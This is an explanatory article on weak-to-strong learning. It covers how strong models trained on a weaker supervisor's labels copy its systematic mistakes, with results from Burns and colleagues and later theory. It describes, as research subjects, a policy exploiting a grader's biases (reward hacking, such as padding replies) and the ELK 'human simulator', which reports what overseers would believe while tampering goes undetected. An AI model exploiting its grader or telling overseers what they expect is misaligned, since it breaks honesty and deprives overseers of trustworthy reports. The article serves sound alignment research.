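# How strong AI models copy or exploit the predictable errors of weaker supervisors

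## How a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, and what can go wrong

Weak-to-strong learning means training an AI model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller model. Some of those judgments are wrong. The model can learn the task the supervisor meant to teach and become better at it than the supervisor. It can also learn to reproduce the supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes. If the judgments are used as a reward, the model can learn to produce whatever the supervisor overrates.

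Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict very large amounts of text, and then adjust its behaviour largely by using human ratings of its answers. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, but their ratings would still steer the training.

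### The setup

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, wanted to study this problem with models that already existed. They put a small model in the place of the human rater and a large one in the place of the future system, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, fine-tuning being further training on a narrower task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
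2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, errors and all. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model again, this time on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its training data.

The student and the ceiling model start out identical and differ only in their labels, so the distance between them shows what the supervisor's mistakes cost. Burns and colleagues express the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

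PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 5/20 = 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

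Researchers need correct labels to compute the ceiling, so they can measure PGR only on tasks with known answers. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 70%, a student at 71% and a ceiling of 74% give 0.25 as well.

PGR also doesn't show which mistakes the student makes. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor in the example is wrong 300 times and the student 250 times. If the supervisor made all 250 of those mistakes too, the student has repeated 83% of the supervisor's mistakes, added none of its own, and given the same answer as the supervisor on 95% of the questions. If the student instead corrected all 300 of the supervisor's mistakes and got 250 other questions wrong, which would be unusual but is possible, the two agree on only 45% of the questions. PGR is 0.25 in both cases, so finding out whether a student copies requires counting the repeated mistakes.

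### Random and systematic error

The harm from wrong labels depends a good deal on whether the student model can predict them. Suppose a teacher marking essays occasionally adds up the points wrong, and nothing in the essay indicates when this will happen. These errors are random. If she also gives long essays higher marks than they deserve, that error is systematic, because anyone can predict it from the essay's length.

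A supervisor with 70% accuracy may make random errors or systematic ones. Suppose it knows every answer but flips 30% of its labels at random. The right answer is still the more common label for every kind of question, by 70 to 30, so a student that learns the more common label can in principle get everything right. Suppose instead that the supervisor is right on every short question and wrong on every long one, and that 30% of the questions are long. The best prediction of the label on a long question is then the wrong answer, and more labels from this supervisor only strengthen that pattern. A student that fits these labels perfectly scores 70%, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0.

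Labels from real weak models are closer to the long-question case. Burns and colleagues note that the errors in their weak models' labels depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Most established methods for correcting a bias in training data start from a bias that somebody has already identified, but a weak model's errors come from what it is unable to do, and nobody has a list of them. People are also a biased source of labels. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on training AI systems by asking people about their values, points to their limited knowledge and their cognitive and ethical biases.

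### Imitation and exploitation

The teacher's weakness for long essays can mislead a trainee marker and a pupil in different ways. The trainee learns from essays the teacher has marked, and comes to overrate long ones too. This is imitation, which means reproducing the supervisor's mistakes on inputs that the learner did not choose. The pupil writes the essays, and he starts to pad them. This is exploitation, which means producing work that scores well because the grader misjudges it. He can do this without knowing about the teacher's bias, by repeating whatever earned him better marks. Her mistakes in adding up marks are less useful to him because he can't predict them, though a pupil who could hand in fifty essays and keep the best mark would benefit from some of those mistakes too.

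Copying the supervisor's answer counts as a failure only when the correct answer doesn't depend on what the supervisor says. If the question is which of two wallpapers the supervisor prefers, a student model that copies her answer is correct.

In AI training, the pupil's counterpart is a model under reinforcement learning, called the policy. The policy produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The grader can be a person or a language model that judges the output, but people are slow, so developers often use a reward model instead. To make one, they show people several replies to the same request, record which reply people prefer, and train a model to predict those preferences. Its predictions then serve as the scores.

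Both failures can therefore occur in a single training run. A reward model learns from human raters, so if they favour long replies, it can learn to favour them too. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer replies. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but left out the reinforcement learning step, and they listed as an open question whether such a reward model would stay reliable once a policy was optimized against it. Their experiments provide evidence about imitation, but exploitation has to be tested separately.

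### The human simulator

The fullest argument for expecting imitation predates these experiments. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center that describes an imaginary vault holding a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to a person. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, and the owner would like to be able to get that information by asking the model.

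So the owner adds a component, which the report calls the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People can give trustworthy answers only for simple scenes, where they are sure what happened, so the owner trains the reporter on those scenes and hopes it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms and reports whether the diamond is there. A human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. The two give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On a scene with undetectable tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while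 the simulator reports that it is safe.

The simulator and the translator tie only if the people who supply the answers never make a mistake. When they do make one, training penalizes the translator for giving the true answer but not the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. In the running example, a reporter that always gave the true answer would contradict 30% of the supervisor's labels, while a perfect simulator would match all of them.

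Christiano and colleagues thought the mistakes were the easier part of the problem. They suggested penalizing only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative, or having another model point out how the person might be wrong. They estimated roughly that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no damage. Error rates in weak-to-strong experiments are far higher. A supervisor with 70% accuracy gets about 3,000 of those 10,000 examples wrong.

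### What greater capability changes

Greater capability can make it easier for training to produce the human simulator, partly because a capable model has usually already learned a great deal about people. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a short essay, argues that a model that has to predict people for its work can reuse that ability to predict their answers, but may have to learn a new ability to put its own internal representations into words.

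The other reason is that a larger predictor can require a more complex translator. The simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, and that stays the same however large the predictor becomes. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. If it represents molecules, atoms, or fields, each further layer makes it harder to translate its internal state into the word "people", and at some point imitating a person becomes the simpler solution. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the layers cannot go on forever. They were looking for any conceivable case in which a training scheme fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator but doesn't estimate how often it would.

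Greater capability also makes it easier to get the truth from a model. Burns and colleagues are hopeful for this reason: a model that can generate complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked for, so the weak labels only have to draw out that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible on its face that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the predictor has worked out. They add that translation may take less computing time, because the simulator has to go through a person's whole chain of inference to answer a single question, while the translator can look up a conclusion the predictor has already reached. This difference may grow with the model. Their counterargument is that human-style inference may take little computation on the training questions, in which case the difference never matters. They considered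 this counterargument weaker than their others, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

The outcome therefore depends largely on which solution is easier to learn, and clever scoring does not easily get around that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator can satisfy the rule by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person watching the footage would consider possible. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler.

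A model that knows more will not necessarily report what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models state what they believe, separately from whether they are correct. The accompanying announcement, *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, reports that models do not necessarily become more honest as they get larger. This is only indirect evidence, because a model that contradicts its own beliefs is different from one that has learned its supervisor's errors. But it is a reason not to treat gains in accuracy as gains in honesty.

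The amount of training also matters. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of 0. Real students train briefly on a limited number of labels, so the result depends on which solution they learn first. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed measuring this in existing models by training them to answer honestly where people can check and then testing them where people cannot. The GPT-4-family students of Burns and colleagues almost always outperformed the much smaller models that had labelled their data, which rules out complete imitation in those runs.

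Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this carries over to human supervisors. Their students had learned from human text, which would not particularly have taught them how a small model goes wrong, so the supervisor's mistakes may have been unusually hard to copy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human mistakes much more easily. The students may also have seen the test tasks, or similar ones, during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to draw out than on a task no person has ever solved.

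## GPT-4-family students trained on labels from much smaller models

Burns and colleagues released their experiment in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They used a series of models that shared the general architecture and pretraining data of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. All the models in the series were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions.

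The students learned three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves so far and writes the best next move. The third was reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicts which of two replies a human labeller preferred, and the labeller's choice counts as the correct label.

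Burns and colleagues trained the students briefly, with two full passes over the data (epochs) for the language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modelling. They set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing their methods, which makes it less likely that they tuned the methods to the results they report.

### Results of plain fine-tuning

Almost every student beat its supervisor after plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, but how close it came to its ceiling depended heavily on the task.

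Results were best on the language tasks. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap. With the smallest supervisor in the series and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 25%. PGR rose when Burns and colleagues used a larger supervisor or a larger student.

Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Performance gap recovered (PGR) exceeded 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. With very weak supervisors, fine-tuning even made some students worse at puzzles than their base models, which had seen recorded games in pretraining. Results improved when a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. This method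 helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Students did worst on reward modelling, where they usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. This task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people preferred.

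A PGR that falls as students grow, as in chess, doesn't show that larger students copy more. In a smaller experiment on images by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The second student was right more often, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much higher. In chess, though, the larger students' accuracy also flattened out, so a rising ceiling doesn't fully explain the falling PGR.

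### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues also tracked the students' accuracy, measured against the correct labels, during training. Accuracy usually climbed throughout when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. With a much smaller supervisor, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch. They saw this in both reward modelling and the language tasks.

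A model overfits when it gets better at matching its training labels but worse at the task. This usually happens because the model sees the same examples repeatedly and memorizes their labels. Memorization can't explain a drop in performance within the first epoch, because the student has not yet seen any example twice. The student must be learning something that carries over from one example to others. A supervisor's habit of preferring long replies would carry over in this way, unlike a single wrong label.

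It makes sense that this would happen late in training. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the student disagrees with its supervisor 190 times, and the student is right in 150 of those cases. Training pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer in all 190. Once the student has learned the task about as well as it will, most of that pressure is towards mistakes.

Burns and colleagues measured how much better each student would have done if training had stopped at the step with the highest accuracy on correct labels. Compared with training to the end, stopping there added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 in the language tasks. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR are 3 points of accuracy. The true benefit may be slightly smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one.

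Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires correct labels, and weak-to-strong learning is meant for tasks where nobody has them. A developer could instead hold back some of the weak labels and stop training when the student matches those best. On the language tasks, this recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. This method counts a copied mistake as a success, so training is likely to stop too late.

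*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea that a good stopping point exists. It proves this for a simplified mathematical model of training in which some labels are flipped. Given enough data, there is with high probability a point in training when the student predicts the true answer for every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

Burns and colleagues tried several other ways to keep students from fitting the weak labels too closely. Standard methods that limit how much or how freely a model's parameters change did not help significantly. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70%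 to 80%. An auxiliary confidence loss, which a later section covers, worked better on the language tasks.

### Counting the copied mistakes

A fall in accuracy suggests that a student is picking up its supervisor's mistakes, but not how many, so Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high for every task and model size, and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

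The student can agree with its supervisor that often only if it repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and a student agrees with it on 800, at most 700 of those agreements can be on correct answers. The student must therefore repeat at least 100 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes.

On yes-or-no questions, the student's accuracy makes it possible to calculate the exact number. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. Where it is wrong, the student either repeats the mistake, and so agrees and is wrong, or gives the other answer, and so disagrees and is right. If e is the supervisor's error rate and b is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, then

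agreement − student accuracy = eb − e(1 − b) = e(2b − 1)

Suppose the student in this example is 75% accurate. Agreement is 80% and e is 0.3, so 0.05 = 0.3 × (2b − 1), which gives b ≈ 0.58. The student repeats 175 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and corrects the other 125. It also gets 75 questions wrong that the supervisor got right.

On yes-or-no questions, a student's agreement with its supervisor falls below the student's accuracy only if the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. Random guessing would repeat half of them, so such a student does better than chance on the questions its supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues report this for only a handful of settings, in which they used the confidence loss.

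The formula doesn't work for chess, because there are many wrong moves and the student can avoid the supervisor's mistake by making a different mistake. With so many wrong moves available, two models are also unlikely to pick the same one by chance, so a repeated mistake in chess is stronger evidence of copying.

A student that repeats a supervisor's mistake may not have learned it from the labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student would have got them wrong anyway. The ceiling model, which is the same large model trained on correct labels, can be used to limit how many repeated mistakes this explains. If it gets 90% of the example's 1,000 questions right, it makes 100 mistakes, so it can share at most 100 of the supervisor's 300. The student shares 175, so on at least 75 of those questions, the same model would have been right if it had trained on correct labels.

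### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues then compared students of different sizes and found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes. They called this surprising, because they had trained all the students to match the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor had got wrong. It also held when they compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the answers instead of just the answers themselves.

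The paper's main text says the students in this trend were trained without early stopping, but the appendix says training on the language tasks was stopped based on the students' accuracy on held-out weak labels. This probably matters little to the overall trend, because agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modelling, where the appendix says there was no early stopping.

In the paper, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This is compatible with the overfitting result, in which accuracy dropped during training when the gap between the models was large. The overfitting result compares a student with the same student at an earlier step, while the agreement result compares different students with each other. A large student can copy more mistakes as its training goes on and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small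 one. The gap also widens when the supervisor gets smaller, and a smaller supervisor usually makes more mistakes to copy.

The invented numbers below show how this can happen. The supervisor is again right on 700 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 300.

| Student | Supervisor's mistakes repeated | Correct where the supervisor was correct | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, end of training | 240 of 300 | 650 of 700 | 71% | 89% |
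| Large, best step | 150 of 300 | 660 of 700 | 81% | 81% |
| Large, end of training | 180 of 300 | 660 of 700 | 78% | 84% |

Between its best step and the end of training, the large student makes 30 more mistakes and loses 3 points of accuracy. It still finishes with 60 fewer copied mistakes than the small student. Burns and colleagues did not publish such counts for each training step, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that the late drop in accuracy consists of copied mistakes.

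The reason larger students copied less is not settled. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. They cite earlier research on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which found that models have surprising difficulty matching each other's predictions, even when they have the capacity to do so.

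A simpler explanation is that larger models know more of the answers. Whatever labels it trains on, a student barely larger than its supervisor will find many of the same questions hard and repeat many of the same mistakes, while a much larger student would get more of those questions right. If so, ceiling models would also share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes as they grew. The published agreement plots don't include ceiling models, so it is hard to tell how much of the trend comes from weaker imitation and how much from greater knowledge.

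Other results in the paper show that the large models had a lot of relevant knowledge. With only five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many language tasks. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the base models and 78% on models that had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the models' activations, and probes on the weakly trained models were clearly more accurate than those models' own answers. However, the probes need correct labels too, so this result helps locate the knowledge but doesn't remove the need for reliable supervision.

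### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the error-copying measurement across student sizes. Several deal with closely related questions.

Two of the papers attribute overfitting to the strength of the student. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from the small open GPT-2 and Pythia families to recognize which of two replies people had preferred as less harmful, with the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 model ended up below its supervisor, which had scored about 91%. The paper attributes this to the large model's expressive power.

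That result is weaker evidence about copying than it looks. Yao and colleagues trained on the same 4,000 or so examples for many epochs, so memorization may have played a part. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would perform just as well, so the large GPT-2 model, which performed worse, must also have made mistakes that its supervisor did not. Yao and colleagues did not count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student repeated.

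Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly claim in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models overfit to wrong labels because they are so good at fitting. They had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters supervise models with 67 or 70 billion on mathematics problems. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs between 7% and 66%. They then asked the supervisor each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently, which raised PGR to between 83% and 120%. A PGR above 100% means the student beat its ceiling.

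The wrong labels had evidently hurt performance. But in the case where PGR started at 7%, the published figures imply that the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart, so each point of accuracy changed PGR by 18 points. Stricter filtering also eventually made results worse, because it removed hard questions along with wrong answers. Shi and colleagues tested only one size of student in each model family, so their experiments can't show whether larger students overfit more.

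Model size alone may not explain how much a student gains from a weaker supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the student's gains, using 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing supervisors, cites this work as evidence that the gains depend on how well the two models complement each other as well as on their accuracy. A student that already has knowledge its supervisor lacks can draw on it when a label is wrong.

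*Accuracy Is Not Value* also gives a more precise account of copying, based on earlier theory, in which a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. This gives some reason to expect larger students to copy more, because they can usually represent more kinds of error. The results of Burns and colleagues don't contradict this account, because a student that can represent an error may still not learn it in one or two passes over a limited dataset.

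*ErrOPD* (2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of error transfer across student sizes, though it studies the reverse situation, in which a large model teaches smaller ones. It planted errors in the teachers, such as ending a list too early, and tested students of three sizes in four model families. The results depended on the formula used to compare the student with the teacher. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving too little probability to something the teacher does, and it raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points on average within 42 training steps. Reverse KL mostly penalizes the student for doing things the teacher would not do, so a teacher's error has little effect on a student that hardly ever makes it. With reverse KL, the error rate rose by less than 0.05 points in every family and at every size.

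Ordinary fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels compares the two models in the same direction as forward KL, the version that passed on errors. The numbers may not apply to weak-to-strong learning, because these students were smaller than their teachers and the errors were artificial. But the results show that the training objective can determine whether a student picks up an error at all.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

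Burns and colleagues write that their experiment may make weak-to-strong learning look better than it will be with human supervisors, because they found that larger models may have more difficulty imitating small ones. One of the main differences they list between their experiment and the problem they care about is that future models will probably predict people far better than these students could predict a small model. They do not claim that large models will keep ignoring their supervisors' mistakes.

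The trend with size could then reverse, because a larger model trained on more human text should generally be better at predicting a person's answer, including a wrong one.

The effect on accuracy could be large. Suppose a student predicts its supervisor well enough to give the same answer 90% of the time, whether the supervisor is right or wrong. If the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, the student gets 630 of those right and corrects only 30 of the 300 mistakes. Its accuracy is 66%, below the supervisor's 70%, however much it knows about the subject.

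Burns and colleagues suggested checking for this by having third graders (about eight or nine years old) supervise the strongest available models. They also suspected that the outcome depends on how easy the supervisor's errors are to imitate, and ran initial tests of this with artificial errors.

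## Labels of equal accuracy with different kinds of mistakes

Random mistakes harm a student less than mistakes it can predict, as in the example of the short and long questions. A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be.

### Three supervisors with 70% accuracy

Let w(x) be the probability that a supervisor gives the wrong label to input x. The supervisor's error rate is the average of w(x) over all inputs, so a supervisor with 70% accuracy has an average of 0.3. On yes-or-no questions, a student matches the labels most often if it answers each input with the label the supervisor is more likely to give. That answer is right where w(x) is below one half and wrong where it is above. This student's accuracy is therefore the share of inputs where w(x) is below one half, which can be very different from the supervisor's accuracy.

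The table compares three supervisors, for a student whose strong ceiling is 100%.

| Supervisor | w(x) | Supervisor's accuracy | Best-fitting student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips labels at random | 0.3 on every input | 70% | 100% | 1 |
| Always wrong on a recognizable 30% of inputs | 1 on those inputs, 0 on the rest | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Usually wrong on a recognizable half of inputs | 0.6 on that half, 0 on the rest | 70% | 50% | −0.67 |

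The supervisor in the bottom row still gets 40% of the hard half right. The student gives the more common label every time, so it gets none of it right and ends up worse than its supervisor. Averaging over many labels removes their randomness, which was the only source of right answers on the hard half.

If the labels are flipped at random, no student can match more of them on new examples than one that always gives the true answer, so learning to give wrong answers brings no benefit.

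These results assume that the student has many labels and that training finds the best fit. If each kind of question has only five labels with random errors, the wrong answer is the more common one about 16% of the time. With 25 labels, this happens less than 2% of the time.

They also assume that the student can represent the true answers and can recognize the 30% of inputs where the supervisor in the middle row fails, which it must do to copy that supervisor. If it can't tell those inputs from the others, about 70% of the labels are right for every kind of input it can distinguish, just as with random flips, and it can learn to answer everything correctly. Whether a mistake is systematic or effectively random therefore depends on which inputs the student can distinguish.

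Random flips are a poor model of the errors of a supervisor that is itself an AI model. Such a supervisor gets the same inputs wrong every time, and no outside process corrupts its labels, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This means that w(x) is always 0 or 1, and the best possible fit to the labels is an exact copy of the supervisor. A student can do better than its supervisor only if something stops it from reaching that fit.

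### Tests with artificial mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They recorded the internal activations of one mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on each question and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor probe used only the first k numbers in each activation, and the student probe used more of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled about 13,000 further questions for the student.

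The student hardly improved on its supervisor. The two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited number of labels and a light penalty on large weights during training.

They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student was now substantially more accurate than its labels. They also combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

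These probes are much simpler than a fully fine-tuned model, so Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned students on language tasks. For each dataset they started from the correct labels and flipped some of them until the accuracy matched that of a real weak model. In different versions they flipped:

- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples where the ceiling model was least confident
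- the examples where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these versions, although the labels were equally accurate. Students learned the mistakes much faster when they were all on the longest prompts than when they came from a real weak model. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. The long-prompt version is close to the middle row of the table, since prompt length is easy for a language model to detect.

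In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the weak model's answer as an opinion ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") and then asked what the student thought. The student could therefore match every label by repeating a word from the prompt. With plain fine-tuning, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. The reported uncertainty on the 0.046 is ±0.108, so the average is hard to distinguish from zero, though the loss did produce real gains on several tasks.

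The large models in this test presumably knew as much about the tasks as they did without the added sentence. Most of the gain disappeared anyway, so a student's knowledge doesn't stop it from copying errors when copying is easy enough. But the test covers only the extreme case, where copying means repeating a word. Predicting a person's mistakes from the question alone is much harder, and the test doesn't show how accurate a model's predictions would have to be before it started copying.

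A supervisor's most natural systematic mistake is probably to fail on hard questions. One response would be to train only on easy questions, which the supervisor labels reliably. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using correct answers and difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them. Models trained only on easy puzzles did better on average than before training, and often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. In the language datasets, large models trained on the easier examples often did well on the rest, but the chess results show that removing wrong labels doesn't guarantee good performance on the questions the supervisor couldn't label.

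### Mistakes that a student cannot fit

According to a general condition from Lang and colleagues, a student surpasses its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then learns nothing from the other words and has no basis for judging a review that contains neither of the two.

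A student that judges reviews by their meaning cannot always match the rule's labels. Suppose one review calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours" and another calls it "a horrible waste of two hours". The rule wrongly labels the first positive and correctly labels the second negative. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so a student that treats them alike can match only one of the labels. If most mislabelled reviews have many close paraphrases with correct labels, the student will match more labels by judging the reviews correctly than by copying the mistakes.

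Lang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the student's error. They call inputs that are close in meaning neighbours, and use a number c to measure how closely the correctly labelled inputs are connected to the mislabelled ones. Roughly, if a student is right on some share of the correctly labelled inputs, the neighbours of those inputs must make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further conditions,

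student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

where d is the share of labels the student contradicts and α is the supervisor's error rate. Without any information about neighbours, the best available bound is d + α. With α = 0.3, d = 0.3 and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most about 20%, instead of 60%. When c is close to 0, the neighbours provide almost no help.

They tested the idea on IMDb film reviews. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On negative reviews, the word rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The estimates of c fit this pattern, at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. This is one small experiment with one very crude supervisor. But the student corrected most of the rule's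 mistakes on negative reviews, even though they were completely predictable from two words, because the rule was hard to express in terms of the meaning that SentenceBERT represents.

A related result is easier to use in practice, because it depends on something that researchers can measure without correct labels. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) studied regression, where the model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the true value. They define the misfit as the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and prove that

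student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. If the student fits the labels perfectly, the misfit is 0 and there is no gain.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student can produce only a certain set of prediction rules, which includes the true rule but usually not the supervisor's. Training picks the rule in the set that is closest to the supervisor's. If the set is convex, as with linear models, that rule is closer to the true rule than the supervisor's is.

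Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only approximate the true rule and has a limited number of labels, which adds error terms to the bound. Outside these conditions, disagreeing with the supervisor is not evidence of improvement, because the student may be making a new mistake.

### When the student can fit them

Both results depend on a limit to what the student can fit, which is a concern for very capable students. With enough labels, a student that can learn the rule "answer as the supervisor would" should end up following it.

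A more capable student may have all of the supervisor's knowledge and still have no simple rule for reproducing the supervisor's particular mixture of knowledge and guesswork, much as a professional pianist would have to work to reproduce a beginner's wrong notes. This fits the finding that larger students in the GPT-4 family copied fewer mistakes. But the difficulty should disappear if the student becomes capable enough to model the supervisor in detail. It should also be smaller if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text by the supervisor, because the student would already have been trained to imitate that supervisor.

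Giving each label less weight in training would only slow the student's movement towards the supervisor. As long as every label pushes the student a little in that direction, enough labels will still make it match the supervisor. Preventing this requires limiting the labels' total influence, for example by giving later labels less and less weight or by stopping training early.

Simple mathematical models of training support the idea that more labels can hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear regression where the student and supervisor are the same kind of model and both train until they stop improving. The student beats the supervisor only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise.

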